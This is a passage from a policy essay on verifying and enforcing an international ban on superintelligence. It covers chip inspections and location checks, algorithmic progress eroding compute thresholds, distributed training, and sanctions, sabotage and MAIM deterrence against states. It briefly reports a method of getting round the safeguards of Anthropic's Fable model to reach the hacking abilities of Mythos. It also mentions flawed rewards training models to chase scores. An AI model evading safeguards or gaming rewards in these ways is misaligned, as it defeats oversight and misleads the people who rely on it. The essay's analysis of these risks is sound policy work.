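Governments would not have to wait that long. Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical access can often replace missing technology. Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to check that none leave. They could also restrict the cables so that, for example, a group of 128 chips has fast internal connections but only a slow link to the outside. That link could carry a chatbot's answers but would be too slow for efficient training with other groups. This would need only small changes to existing equipment, though new methods of distributed training could make the restriction less effective.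 If inspectors still could not tell what chips were doing, MIRI's draft would require the operator to turn them off.

Scher and Thiergart also describe a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip and destroys it if someone tampers with the enclosure. They think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips, which would be quicker than waiting for new ones. Ansari would accept weaker security, where tampering is possible but leaves traces, as with the seals nuclear inspectors use.

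In August 2025 Scher and colleagues thought that existing models could not obviously do much to advance superintelligence, so inspectors could focus on preventing new training. A year later Claude was leading part of Anthropic's AI research. Inspectors would now also have to check that existing models were not doing forbidden research, a problem that MIRI's draft mostly avoids. Scher and colleagues say that this is much harder and would require more invasive measures. Slow cables would not help, because a model can do research without exchanging much data with the outside.

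### Checking where chips are

Checking a chip's location has advanced more in 2026 than any other hardware control, because the United States wants to enforce its export rules. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains the usual method. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a signal, the chip replies with proof of its identity, and the server measures the delay. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond and the signal must go both ways, so a chip whose reply arrives within ten milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Such a reply to a server in Kuala Lumpur would show that the chip was not in Beijing.

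Ansari reports an estimate that the method's network of several dozen servers would cost under $1 million over several years. The method's weak point is the secret key that identifies the chip, because anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. A chip that never goes online does not reply, but its silence would be a reason to look for it.

Nvidia will require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its tracking tool, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, a tiny fraction of the world total. A bill, the Chip Security Act, would make location checks compulsory for exported chips. The semiconductor industry's association called the bill's requirements untested and potentially unworkable. But Bill Foster, a congressman sponsoring the bill,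 says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could meet them, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales to* that congressional leaders agreed in December to attach the bill to the annual defence legislation, though it was not yet law. The bill would reveal only where chips are. It would not show what they compute or allow anyone to turn them off. Foster plans to propose a stricter rule in 2027, requiring every advanced chip to verify its licence before going online.

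### Researchers, whistleblowers and spies

Monitoring chips is a poor way to enforce the restrictions on research in MIRI's draft. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that about half of the innovations in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. That is less than half the number the draft would let anyone own without monitoring. However, a discovery made on so few chips may not work in a large model, and testing it at full scale would require many more chips and be easier to notice.

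Scher lists 28 ways to check for forbidden research, and many of them depend on people. Inspectors could work permanently inside AI companies, as American nuclear inspectors have done at power plants since 1978. Governments could interview researchers and track who employs them. Scher guesses that making the research illegal would by itself cut research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, because most people obey the law and investors avoid illegal projects. This guess probably would not apply to a secret government project.

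Whistleblowers are more useful against a secret government project. Governments could start a whistleblower programme without new technology. The US financial regulator gives informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. MIRI's draft would also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. A large secret data centre needs builders, cooling engineers, suppliers and researchers, any of whom might talk, but a small, loyal team would be much harder to expose this way.

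Interviews have the same weakness, since they work only if people tell the truth or the interviewer can tell that they are lying. The draft lets a researcher's own government supervise the interview to prevent mistreatment, but a researcher who knew about a secret state project would then have to reveal it in front of that state's officials. Lie detectors are too unreliable to solve this.

Intelligence agencies do not need another country's consent to look for violations there. But their evidence is hard to share, because showing how they got it may expose a spy or a method, and other governments cannot easily confirm it.

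AI could weaken all the methods that depend on people. If models did most of the research, fewer people would know about a secret project and be able to report it. But governments could monitor AI systems more closely than they could lawfully monitor people. Scher and Thiergart suggest training models to refuse to help break international agreements. They think this is probably feasible for current models after a few years' work but might be extremely difficult for more capable ones.

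### How much several weak checks add up to

Suppose five checks each have a 30% chance of finding a secret site. If the checks are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.7^5, or about 17%, so there is about an 83% chance that at least one will find it. This is the main advantage of using several checks.

The figure falls if the checks tend to fail together. In every row of this table, each check still finds 30% of all secret sites on average:

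| How the checks are related | Chance that at least one finds the site |
|---|---|
| Independent | 83% |
| Each finds 50% of careless sites and 10% of careful ones, in equal numbers | 69% |
| Each finds 60% of careless sites and no careful ones, in equal numbers | 49% |
| All succeed or all fail | 30% |

Even these averages are too optimistic about a determined state, because it would choose to be careful. The five checks would find its site 41% of the time in the second row and never in the third. A government could weaken several layers at once by putting its project on a closed military base and staffing it with loyal people, even though the layers are technically "largely independent", as Baker and colleagues call them.

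False alarms would also add up. If each of five independent checks wrongly flagged 5% of innocent sites, 23% of those sites would be flagged at least once. Among 200 innocent sites, that would be about 45, more than the number of challenge inspections allowed in one country over two years. Governments might also hesitate to use the inspections they were allowed. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives members a right to short-notice inspections that the inspected country cannot refuse, but Scher notes that no member has ever used it.

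### Military and commercial secrets

Inspectors who can tell what a chip is doing may also learn things its owner wants to keep secret. Companies fear that rivals will steal their models and methods. Armed forces do not want an enemy to know what they compute, or even where. An enemy could use a register of every large data centre to choose targets.

Scher and colleagues include several protections in their draft. Inspectors could not take data or storage devices away from a training site, and the technical body would log who had looked at what. But the technical body would have to pass everything it received, unfiltered, to the United States and China. A British company that reported a medium-sized training run would in effect be showing its code and data to both governments. Sharing the code might be tolerable, because such runs could use only approved methods, but the data might include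 medical records or trade secrets.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting devices on every cable between a data centre and the outside world to calculate hashes of all the traffic. A hash is a short code calculated from a larger piece of data. Any change to the data changes the hash, but nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data. Inspectors would receive only the hashes.

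Later the inspectors would choose some of the hashes and ask for the original data. The operator would send it to a separate secure facility, which would check it against the hashes and the declared work without showing it to the inspectors. If the operator had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of catching at least one false record. A simple device that splits the light in an optical cable would let the operator see everything the inspectors received and confirm that no secrets were leaking.

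Nobody has built the system yet, but Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost only about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The system would make it hard to get the results of secret work out of a data centre unnoticed, but it would not stop the work. It would also need guards or cameras to make sure there were no other cables. Both sides would have to trust the facility that examined the data, and Scher and Thiergart call computers that rival states both trust "a tall order".

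Hashes protect companies better than they protect armed forces, which may not want foreign equipment or inspectors near their computers. For sensitive sites, MIRI's draft would allow more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues concede that other members might see this as unfair. The exception would also mean lighter inspection at military data centres, where a government that wanted to cheat would most likely do so.

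## Whether the limit would hold as AI becomes cheaper to build

A limit on training compute can prevent dangerous AI models only while they take a lot of compute to train, and better methods reduce the amount needed every year. At some point a developer could build one without exceeding the limit, or exceed it with so few chips that inspectors would never find them. The fifth premise of the argument for prevention would then fail.

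### How fast the requirement is falling

In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated from hundreds of language models built between 2012 and 2023 that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, methods became nearly three times as efficient each year. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to reproduce this gain by testing individual innovations and could account for about a 2.1-fold gain a year.

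A later estimate is about twice as high as the threefold figure. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. Most tests become too easy within a few years or even months, so no single one covers a long period. The researchers assumed that

score = σ(α(*C* − *D*)),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the test's difficulty, α is how steeply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. Fitting all the scores together puts old and new models on one scale, so that researchers can compare the compute they needed for the same capability. The estimated gain was about sixfold a year. It is a rough average, because some models are better at code and others at images, and the scale reduces all of this to one number.

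The compute used in the largest training runs has also been growing, by about fivefold a year according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If methods improve threefold a year at the same time, the combined gain is fifteenfold. A cap on the size of training runs would have cut that to threefold, which still compounds to more than a hundredfold in five years.

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities, although compute is still "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Kaplan reported that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that outside estimates were usually too high. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill applies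 only above 10^26 operations, so it would not have covered these models.

Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, drew the same conclusion about such laws. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, McCandlish said relying on a 10^26 threshold had left the Hugging Face attack outside regulation. Anthropic has recommended 10^25 since June. It believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so the lower threshold might bring in more of its own models than theirs.

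backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, saw the figures as very bad news for agreements that depend on checking compute. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" models leaves room for the strongest ones to have used more. Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5 might have needed 3 × 10^26 operations. Even if newer methods are three times as efficient, a company would still need 10^26 to match it. That is a reasonable caution, but it moves the problem back by only a year or so at the rates above.

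### What this does to a threshold

If methods improve by a factor of *g* each year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls from 10^26 to 10^24 operations in log(100)/log(*g*) years, which is 4.2 years if *g* is 3 and 2.6 years if *g* is 6. MIRI's draft agreement caps compute at 10^24 operations, which 16 unmonitored H100 chips could reach in about two years.

Governments could keep lowering the threshold, but they would also have to reduce the number of chips that people may own without monitoring. Otherwise, people could build more and more capable models with 16 unmonitored chips. The table shows how long it would be before the allowance had to fall below a single H100.

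Other MIRI researchers have also published figures for algorithmic progress. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates from threefold to as much as 60-fold a year. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) assumes 1.5-fold if a treaty restricts research.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | From 10^26 to 10^24 | Allowance falls below one chip |
|---|---|---|
| **1.5-fold** (Rahman's assumption under a treaty) | 11.4 years | 6.8 years |
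| **2.1-fold** (Gundlach and colleagues) | 6.2 years | 3.7 years |
| **Threefold** (the 2024 estimate) | 4.2 years | 2.5 years |
| **Sixfold** (Ho and colleagues) | 2.6 years | 1.5 years |
| **60-fold** (top of Barnett's range) | 1.1 years | 0.7 years |

These times apply to capabilities that already exist, and superintelligence presumably needs more computation. Suppose, for illustration, that it would take 10^30 operations with today's methods. The requirement would fall to 10^24 in 12.6 years if algorithms became three times as efficient each year, or in 7.7 years if they became six times as efficient each year. A low threshold could therefore delay superintelligence for longer than the first calculation suggests, but could not prevent it unless algorithmic progress slowed a great deal.

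Cheaper chips add to the problem. Scher and Thiergart estimate that computing per dollar improves about 1.3-fold a year. Combined with a threefold yearly gain from better methods, this would cut the cost of a given capability almost fourfold a year. A treaty that controlled chip factories could slow the improvement in hardware, but it would not provide similar control over methods.

The technology for checking a limit may also arrive after the limit has stopped restraining much. On Ansari's figures, meters inside chips would take between five and a half and eight years to develop and spread. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, it would drop by a factor of between about 420 and 6,600 in that time.

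### Whether a limit would also slow research

All these calculations assume that algorithmic progress would continue at the same rate under a limit. Gundlach and colleagues give a reason to doubt this, because they found that some methods save much more compute in large training runs than in small ones. The transformer needed about an eighth as much compute as an older design, the LSTM, to reach a low level of performance, and a twenty-ninth as much to reach a higher one. They extrapolated that at 2023 training budgets it would need less than a three-hundredth as much.

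A developer limited to small training runs would therefore gain less from such a method, and might not notice its importance. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that restrictions on compute could substantially slow algorithmic progress. But their experiments used very small models, so their figures for 2023 depend on a long extrapolation.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks the slowdown would probably be small if compute stayed constant. In one invented example, a company trains a new model with three times as much compute as its previous one, and the company's methods appear to have become three times as efficient. At the old scale, the new methods are still 2.5 times as efficient as the old ones. Most of the gain remains because the company is comparing methods that are only a year apart.

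Davidson's reply is convincing for a freeze at the present level. But MIRI's draft would require a company that now trains with 10^26 operations to shrink its runs a hundredfold. At that size, developers could lose much more of the benefit of methods that work best in large runs.

Experiments need compute too. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

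software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (compute for research)^0.45.

If a treaty cut the compute for research by 99% and left the labour unchanged, progress would fall to about an eighth of its former rate. Tadepalli also estimates that, after allowing for the extra compute Anthropic probably gave its researchers, AI caused less than half of the company's recent speed-up, compared with METR's rough figure of 80%. If this is right, limiting compute for research would slow the feedback loop more than limiting training runs alone.

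A ban on research would reduce the labour in the formula. Scher guessed that at most 10% of it would remain. If that much remained and compute for research fell to a hundredth of its earlier level, progress would run at about 4% of its former rate. Real research would probably not slow that much, because developers have published many methods that nobody has fully exploited, and a secret state project could keep its best people. Rahman assumes progress of 1.5-fold a year, which is about 37% of the threefold rate on a logarithmic scale and allows for much more evasion.

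The main reason to restrict research as well as compute is to slow the search for better methods. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

The proposal that LessWrong users call Plan A would instead require developers to publish their methods. According to backslashN, this was supposed to be safe because governments would monitor every group of chips large enough to use those methods. Anthropic's figures make that assumption harder to defend.

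AI-led research could undo much of the benefit of restricting human researchers. In Tadepalli's formula, 43 times as much research labour would make up for a hundredfold cut in compute. Nobody could recruit and hide that many human researchers, but a developer could run many copies of a model. The copies would need chips, which limits how many a developer could run. Even so, Barnett thinks that restrictions aimed at human researchers would be far less effective once AI could automate their work. McCandlish also expects that AI-led research could speed up progress without training runs growing much larger.

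### Limiting results instead of compute

A law could avoid part of the problem by limiting how good a model is rather than how much compute is used to train it. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies agree on common limits based partly on pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. Better methods lower the loss even if the compute stays the same, so they would still bring a model closer to the limit.

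Kaplan objects that loss does not reflect the second stage of training, in which a model practises tasks and learns from rewards. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, citing Kaplan's article, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's version of an index of general capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

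*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by the blogger thezvi, adds that the scores are hard to compare between companies because training data and the way models divide up text differ. A limit on pretraining alone might also lead developers to do more of the second stage. Kaplan warns that flawed rewards in that stage can train models to chase scores or behave in other unwanted ways.

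Kaplan would combine several measures, including tests of finished models, checks on how much AI speeds up research, outside auditors inside companies, and a delay before a new model helps build the next. Together these should track capability much better than compute does. But the tests come after training, and nobody can yet prove to another country that every copy of a trained model has been deleted. A compute limit may therefore still be worth keeping in a treaty between rivals, alongside the tests, because it applies before training, even though compute is a poor measure of capability.

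### Training on many small sites

Developers could use distributed training to evade a limit even if the compute they need does not fall. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) use the term only for training that one organisation coordinates across several sites. In decentralised training, people pool their computers over the internet and nobody is in charge. Large companies already use distributed training. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 in more than one data centre, and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5.

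Chips that train a model together normally exchange results at every step, which requires very fast connections. With newer methods, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their results. This can reduce communication by a factor of up to 500, so an ordinary internet connection may be enough. The copies diverge between exchanges, which wastes some computing.

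Rahman calculated whether a well-funded developer could use such methods to break MIRI's own limits. In the model, no site has more computing power than 16 H100s, the sites communicate at 100 megabits per second, and the developer has about two years. The authorities are actively looking for secret training. The useful compute is

*C*(useful) = *C* × *η* × *χ*,

where *C* is the number of operations the chips perform. The factor *η* accounts for what is lost because the sites communicate slowly and their copies diverge. The factor *χ* accounts for the small memory at each site, which forces the developer to train a smaller model than would be ideal for that much compute. The law would presumably count operations without the second adjustment, so the table gives both figures.

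| Limit exceeded | Sites | Cost of hardware | Useful compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10^24** (MIRI's draft) | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| **10^25** (EU AI Act) | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| **10^26** (California's SB 53, a transparency law) | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

Rahman concludes that distributed training can exceed every existing or proposed threshold. This is hard to dispute for the 10^24 threshold, which one site could almost reach alone in the same time. The conclusion is less alarming than it sounds for the 10^26 limit at the top of the table. A developer could break that limit by spending $3.8 billion, but the model would be only about as good as one from an efficient run a fifth of that size. This comparison is somewhat harsh, because developers often choose to train small models for longer than the ideal to make use of their lower running costs.

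The highest figures are also uncertain. The largest published training run of this kind used 4.8 × 10^23 operations, about 0.5% of 10^26. Methods may improve, but nobody has shown that thousands of small sites could train one model together.

The largest operation would also need about 75,000 chips. That is a small part of the million or so that might have no known owner, so obtaining them is possible, but buying, installing and maintaining them at thousands of sites would involve a lot of people. Kryś and colleagues make the related point that spreading training across sites does not reduce the number of chips a developer needs.

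Rahman therefore recommends tracking chips, paying whistleblowers and allowing short-notice inspections. Monitoring internet traffic for signs of the training would probably fail. Rahman also recommends that MIRI's draft limit the memory at an unmonitored site as well as its computing speed. The memory limit would raise the cost of a 10^25 FLOP training run by about half. Rahman thinks these measures together would make distributed training detectable again, but rates chip tracking as only moderately effective against a state and whistleblowing as weak. Both are much more promising against companies.

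### Released models and computing after training

An evader can take an open-weight model, whose developers have published its weights, and train it further after somebody else has paid for most of the training. On MIRI's assumptions, 16 unmonitored H100s could reach the draft's limit of 10^23 operations on such further training in about ten weeks. Kryś and colleagues note that the later stages of training are also particularly easy to spread over several sites.

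According to Barnett, the weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a cheap hard drive. A model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train and only a few to run. Using it on a large scale still takes a lot of specialised hardware, as Kryś and colleagues point out, so chip controls would continue to limit how many copies one group could run. This limit would slow an automated research project, but it would not stop a small group from misusing a single dangerous model.

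Today's open models are not superintelligent, so governments could still impose a limit on later ones, though each release makes this harder. If someone published the weights of a model that could do most AI research by itself, restricting training would no longer be enough. Inspectors would also have to monitor how people used even small groups of chips.

Computing done after training also weakens the limit. "Reasoning" models work on a problem for longer before answering, and developers train them to use the extra time well. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that moving from conventional to reasoning models brought about the same improvement as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, although each answer costs much more. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of four measures and attributed this to reasoning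 models.

A threshold that counts all training operations would include the extra training but not the computing used to answer questions. Models could therefore become more capable in use than governments expected when they set the threshold. Barnett replies that dangerous amounts of this computing might be possible only at large sites, which inspectors would already be watching. That would help if the inspectors monitored what the models did as well as whether anyone was training a new one.

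An approach other than deep learning might need far less compute, or no training at all. For instance, researchers who copied the structure of a human brain into software would need computing to run the copy but might never do anything a law would call training. This remains speculative, but the brain offers a rough guide to what is possible. A common estimate is that it performs 10^15 operations a second, though plausible values range over several orders of magnitude. At that rate, a 30-year-old's brain has performed about 10^24 operations, the same as MIRI's limit.

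The comparison is a reason to doubt that any law of nature keeps human-level intelligence above a threshold that governments can monitor. It overstates how efficiently the brain learns, because it leaves out the large contribution evolution made before birth, and nobody knows how to build a machine that learns as efficiently as the brain.

### How much computing a limit would have to cover

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, rejects the idea of governing AI as a single technology. He regards it as an outgrowth of distributed computing, made up of chips, networks, data and software that people use throughout the economy. Governing AI in general would therefore mean controlling the whole digital world.

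In 2026, inspectors enforcing a compute limit could ignore phones, laptops and nearly all office computers, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips. But algorithmic progress makes Mueller's objection stronger each year. Barnett thinks limits on compute would probably become infeasible if, for example, one consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model. A government would then have to inspect computers in people's homes.

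Barnett lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Some are reversible, such as states' refusal of inspections. Barnett rates five as almost impossible to reverse: continued algorithmic progress, new approaches to AI, the development of a dangerous model, the release of a dangerous model, and the release of one that can survive on its own. Distributed training and the spread of untracked chips fall in between.

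*The Closing Window* gives no date for any of this. Barnett sees no clear points of no return, because nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or can tell before training a model what it will be able to do. The paper recommends acting early by tracking chips, keeping their production concentrated, developing ways to monitor them, requiring companies to report capabilities, and starting talks between the United States and China. These steps would cost much less than a halt and would make one easier to impose later, but they would not slow algorithmic progress in the meantime.

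## What could be done about a state that refuses

The argument for prevention also depends on its sixth premise, that someone can stop a breach once it is detected, even when a powerful state is behind it. A state could defy a ban on superintelligence by never joining, by joining and cheating in secret, or by leaving openly. Other governments could respond to each in much the same ways, from closing their markets to bombing a data centre. How well those responses worked would depend on the kind of refusal, and even more on which state was refusing.

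### Who could order each response

| Response | Who can order it | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| **Closing markets to the state's AI products** | Any government, for its own market | Nobody, though trade rules limit some bans |
| **Refusing to sell it chips and chip-making machines** | Governments of the supplier countries | Any major supplier that keeps selling |
| **Sanctions that bind every country** | UN Security Council | The United States, China, Russia, Britain or France |
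| **Cyber sabotage** | Security Council, though states usually act alone and in secret | The same five, if anyone asks the Council |
| **Military force** | Security Council, or a state defending itself | The same five, except in self-defence |

The Security Council needs nine of its 15 votes to act, and each of its five permanent members has a veto. The General Assembly can recommend sanctions but can't make them compulsory. A veto can also weaken existing sanctions. In March 2024 Russia used its veto to end the UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea, although it had voted for those sanctions.

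The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included a way around the Security Council veto. After a complaint, UN sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so a permanent member could use its veto to restore sanctions but not to block them. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025 and the sanctions came back, though Russia and China refused to recognise them. An AI treaty could include a similar procedure, but only if all five permanent members accepted it in advance.

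The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues relies less on the UN. Its members would normally begin with trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. If these failed, or in an emergency, any member could take "Protective Actions", which include hacking a project, seizing its chips or destroying them by military force. That member would have to state publicly what would end the attack, and could not use the attack to take territory or change a government. The other members would promise not to retaliate.

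This part of the draft has a weak legal basis. The UN Charter prohibits the threat or use of force between states, unless the Security Council authorises it or a state is defending itself "if an armed attack occurs". Scher and colleagues invoke self-defence and argue that it may have to include striking first. Many lawyers accept a first strike against an attack that is about to happen, but training a model is not an attack, and governments disagree about how dangerous it is. When Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 to keep Iraq from getting a nuclear weapon, the Security Council condemned it unanimously. A treaty also binds only its members, so it could not remove an outsider's right not to be attacked.

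### A state that never joins

Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by the United States and China to get nearly every other country to join, using sanctions if necessary. That is plausible for countries that import their chips. According to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15%, the European Union 5%, and everyone else about 5%. If the suppliers cut off one of these importing countries, it would have little hardware for training AI after a few years.

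The United States has tried since 2022 to keep advanced AI chips from China, which is a much harder target than most states that refuse regulation would be. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand of these chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The *Financial Times* found that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's restricted chips reached China in three months of 2025. In December 2025, American prosecutors announced that they had broken up a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of chips.

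If all 140,000 smuggled chips were H100s in one place, running at 40% of their top speed, they could perform 10^26 operations in three weeks. The chips actually went to many buyers and were a small share of the world's total. Smuggling on this scale would not let a country keep up with the American companies, but it would be far too much for a treaty meant to account for every group of more than 16 chips.

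China has also made progress with its own chips. According to its specifications, Huawei's Ascend 910C, which became widely available in 2025, does about four fifths as many operations per second as Nvidia's H100 from 2022. Making enough chips was a bigger problem. An American official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, while Nvidia was selling millions. The controls on chip-making machines seem to have held China back more than the controls on chips, because it is much easier to smuggle a few thousand processors than to smuggle the machines for a factory and find engineers to maintain them.

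American policy on chip sales to China has changed repeatedly. In April 2025 the government stopped sales of the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia had designed for China. It allowed them again in July, and in August it agreed to take 15% of the revenue. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip. In December President Trump said Nvidia could sell China the much more powerful H200, with 25% of the revenue going to the government. By late 2026 Congress was moving toward tighter controls, with its plan to require location checks on exported chips.

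These reversals show a weakness in export controls that better policing would not fix. The supplying country's companies lose sales and lobby to get them back. A treaty would have some advantages over the American controls, because China would help enforce it and inspectors could follow chips from the factory. But its members would have to keep refusing profitable sales for as long as the ban lasted.

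### Export controls on a finished model

Chip controls do not restrict access to a model that already exists. In June 2026 the United States used export law to restrict that kind of access. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the order arrived on 12 June and barred every foreign national from the company's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including some of Anthropic's own employees. The company could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

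Officials had learned of a way to get round Fable's safeguards and use the hacking abilities of Mythos, the model underneath. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and had exposed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. It warned that applying the same standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments". On 26 June the government let selected organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos again, and four days later it lifted the controls entirely. Fortune (2026) reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said officials had worked with the company to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests.

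The legal authority for the order was doubtful. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, calls the order unprecedented. The Commerce Department had previously advised that using software over the internet was not an export, and a bill in Congress would have given it the power it now claimed. A customer with employees in Canada sued.

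The episode is good evidence that a government can cut off a model's foreign users within hours if the developer is under its jurisdiction and obeys. The order did not depend on a treaty, a court or a foreign government. But it restricted only who could use the models, not what Anthropic could train next. Such an order would be useful against a state that rented American AI for forbidden research, but not against one that had its own models or downloaded weights.

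The order also fitted badly with American chip policy. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, who found it absurd to favour selling advanced chips to China while banning Britain from the best American models. The AI critic Gary Marcus warned that the order might persuade Chinese-born researchers in American companies to go home. Their departure would help China reduce the American lead that the order was meant to protect.

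### A state that cheats in secret

A member that cheats is harder to punish than an outsider because other governments must first agree that it has cheated. Under the draft agreement, an accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it. The Executive Council can then order more monitoring, make the state give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions.

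Much of the evidence against a state might have to stay secret, and governments remember that the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons that turned out not to exist. Allies might therefore refuse to join sanctions based on a secret report, and the accused state could use the delay to finish its work or move its chips.

Cyber sabotage suits this case better than the others. A government that denies having a project can't easily complain that someone has damaged it, and the attacker doesn't have to publish its evidence. Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet, software that the United States and Israel reportedly used to destroy many Iranian uranium centrifuges. But secrecy removes the safeguards in the draft, since a covert attack can't come with a public statement of its purpose and limits.

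### A state that leaves, and breakout time

Under the draft, a state that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice. Before it leaves, it must ship out or permanently disable its large groups of AI chips and its chip-making equipment. It would still face Protective Actions afterward if it worked toward superintelligence. A government that left for an unrelated reason might accept these terms, but one that left to race toward superintelligence would probably keep the chips.

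The important quantity is then breakout time. A state with no chips or factories would have to build an industry first, which Scher and colleagues think might take a decade or more. A state that already has chips can skip this slowest step. The table shows how long training runs of different sizes would take on H100s running at 40% of their top speed.

| Chips on hand | 10^26 operations | 10^27 operations | 10^28 operations |
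|---|---|---|---|
| **10,000** | 289 days | 8 years | 79 years |
| **100,000** | 29 days | 289 days | 8 years |
| **1,000,000** | 3 days | 29 days | 289 days |

Nobody knows which column, if any, would produce superintelligence. The times are also too short in that they leave out the work of connecting the chips, preparing the data and reviving research that the treaty had stopped. But better methods would make the columns further to the left more dangerous. If a million chips could finish in a month, trade sanctions would come much too late, and other states would have to choose quickly between sabotage, force and doing nothing.

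Destroying most existing chips would lengthen breakout time, but it would also take away AI services that people already use. Scher and colleagues chose to leave the chips in place under inspection, and they admit that breakout time may then be too short. They mention several ways to lengthen it. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's chips, chips could require regular approval from several countries to keep working, or the main data centres could be in third countries that would seize them if the owner left the agreement.

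These devices would work faster than sanctions and hurt fewer people than missiles. But armed forces would strongly oppose them, because a rival could use the same switch at the start of a war, or a hacker could find it. The third countries would also have to be willing to seize a superpower's property.

### When the violator is the United States or China

The United States and China can each veto Security Council resolutions, and the draft agreement gives them the same power in its Executive Council. This veto does not stop another member from acting alone. But a finding that a Protective Action was unjustified would need the Executive Council's consensus, so either country could attack a third on poor evidence and then block any censure.

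Economic pressure on China or the United States would invite retaliation. In October 2025 China announced broad export controls on rare earths, metals needed to make many weapons and electronic products. Each country could withhold something the other needed, and a few weeks later they agreed to a trade truce. China suspended its new controls, and the United States suspended a new rule that would have extended its own export controls to many more Chinese-owned companies.

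In late 2026, the United States is more openly resistant than China, since Trump refuses to slow AI development. Chatham House, a British think tank, argues that China can't accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training methods. It considers an enforceable agreement currently politically untenable for both countries.

No outside body can therefore enforce a ban against either power. Each would have to deter the other, and some strategists think the two powers will end up doing so without a treaty.

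### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a system called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power refrains from attacking because the other would strike back. Under MAIM, a state that tried to gain sole control of superintelligence would expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it finished.

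The responses escalate from spying and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and wider hostilities. States would explain in advance what they would not tolerate, and would build data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. They would also avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals could no longer attack them. The most clearly forbidden activity is fully autonomous recursive self-improvement, which Hendrycks and colleagues call "intelligence recursion".

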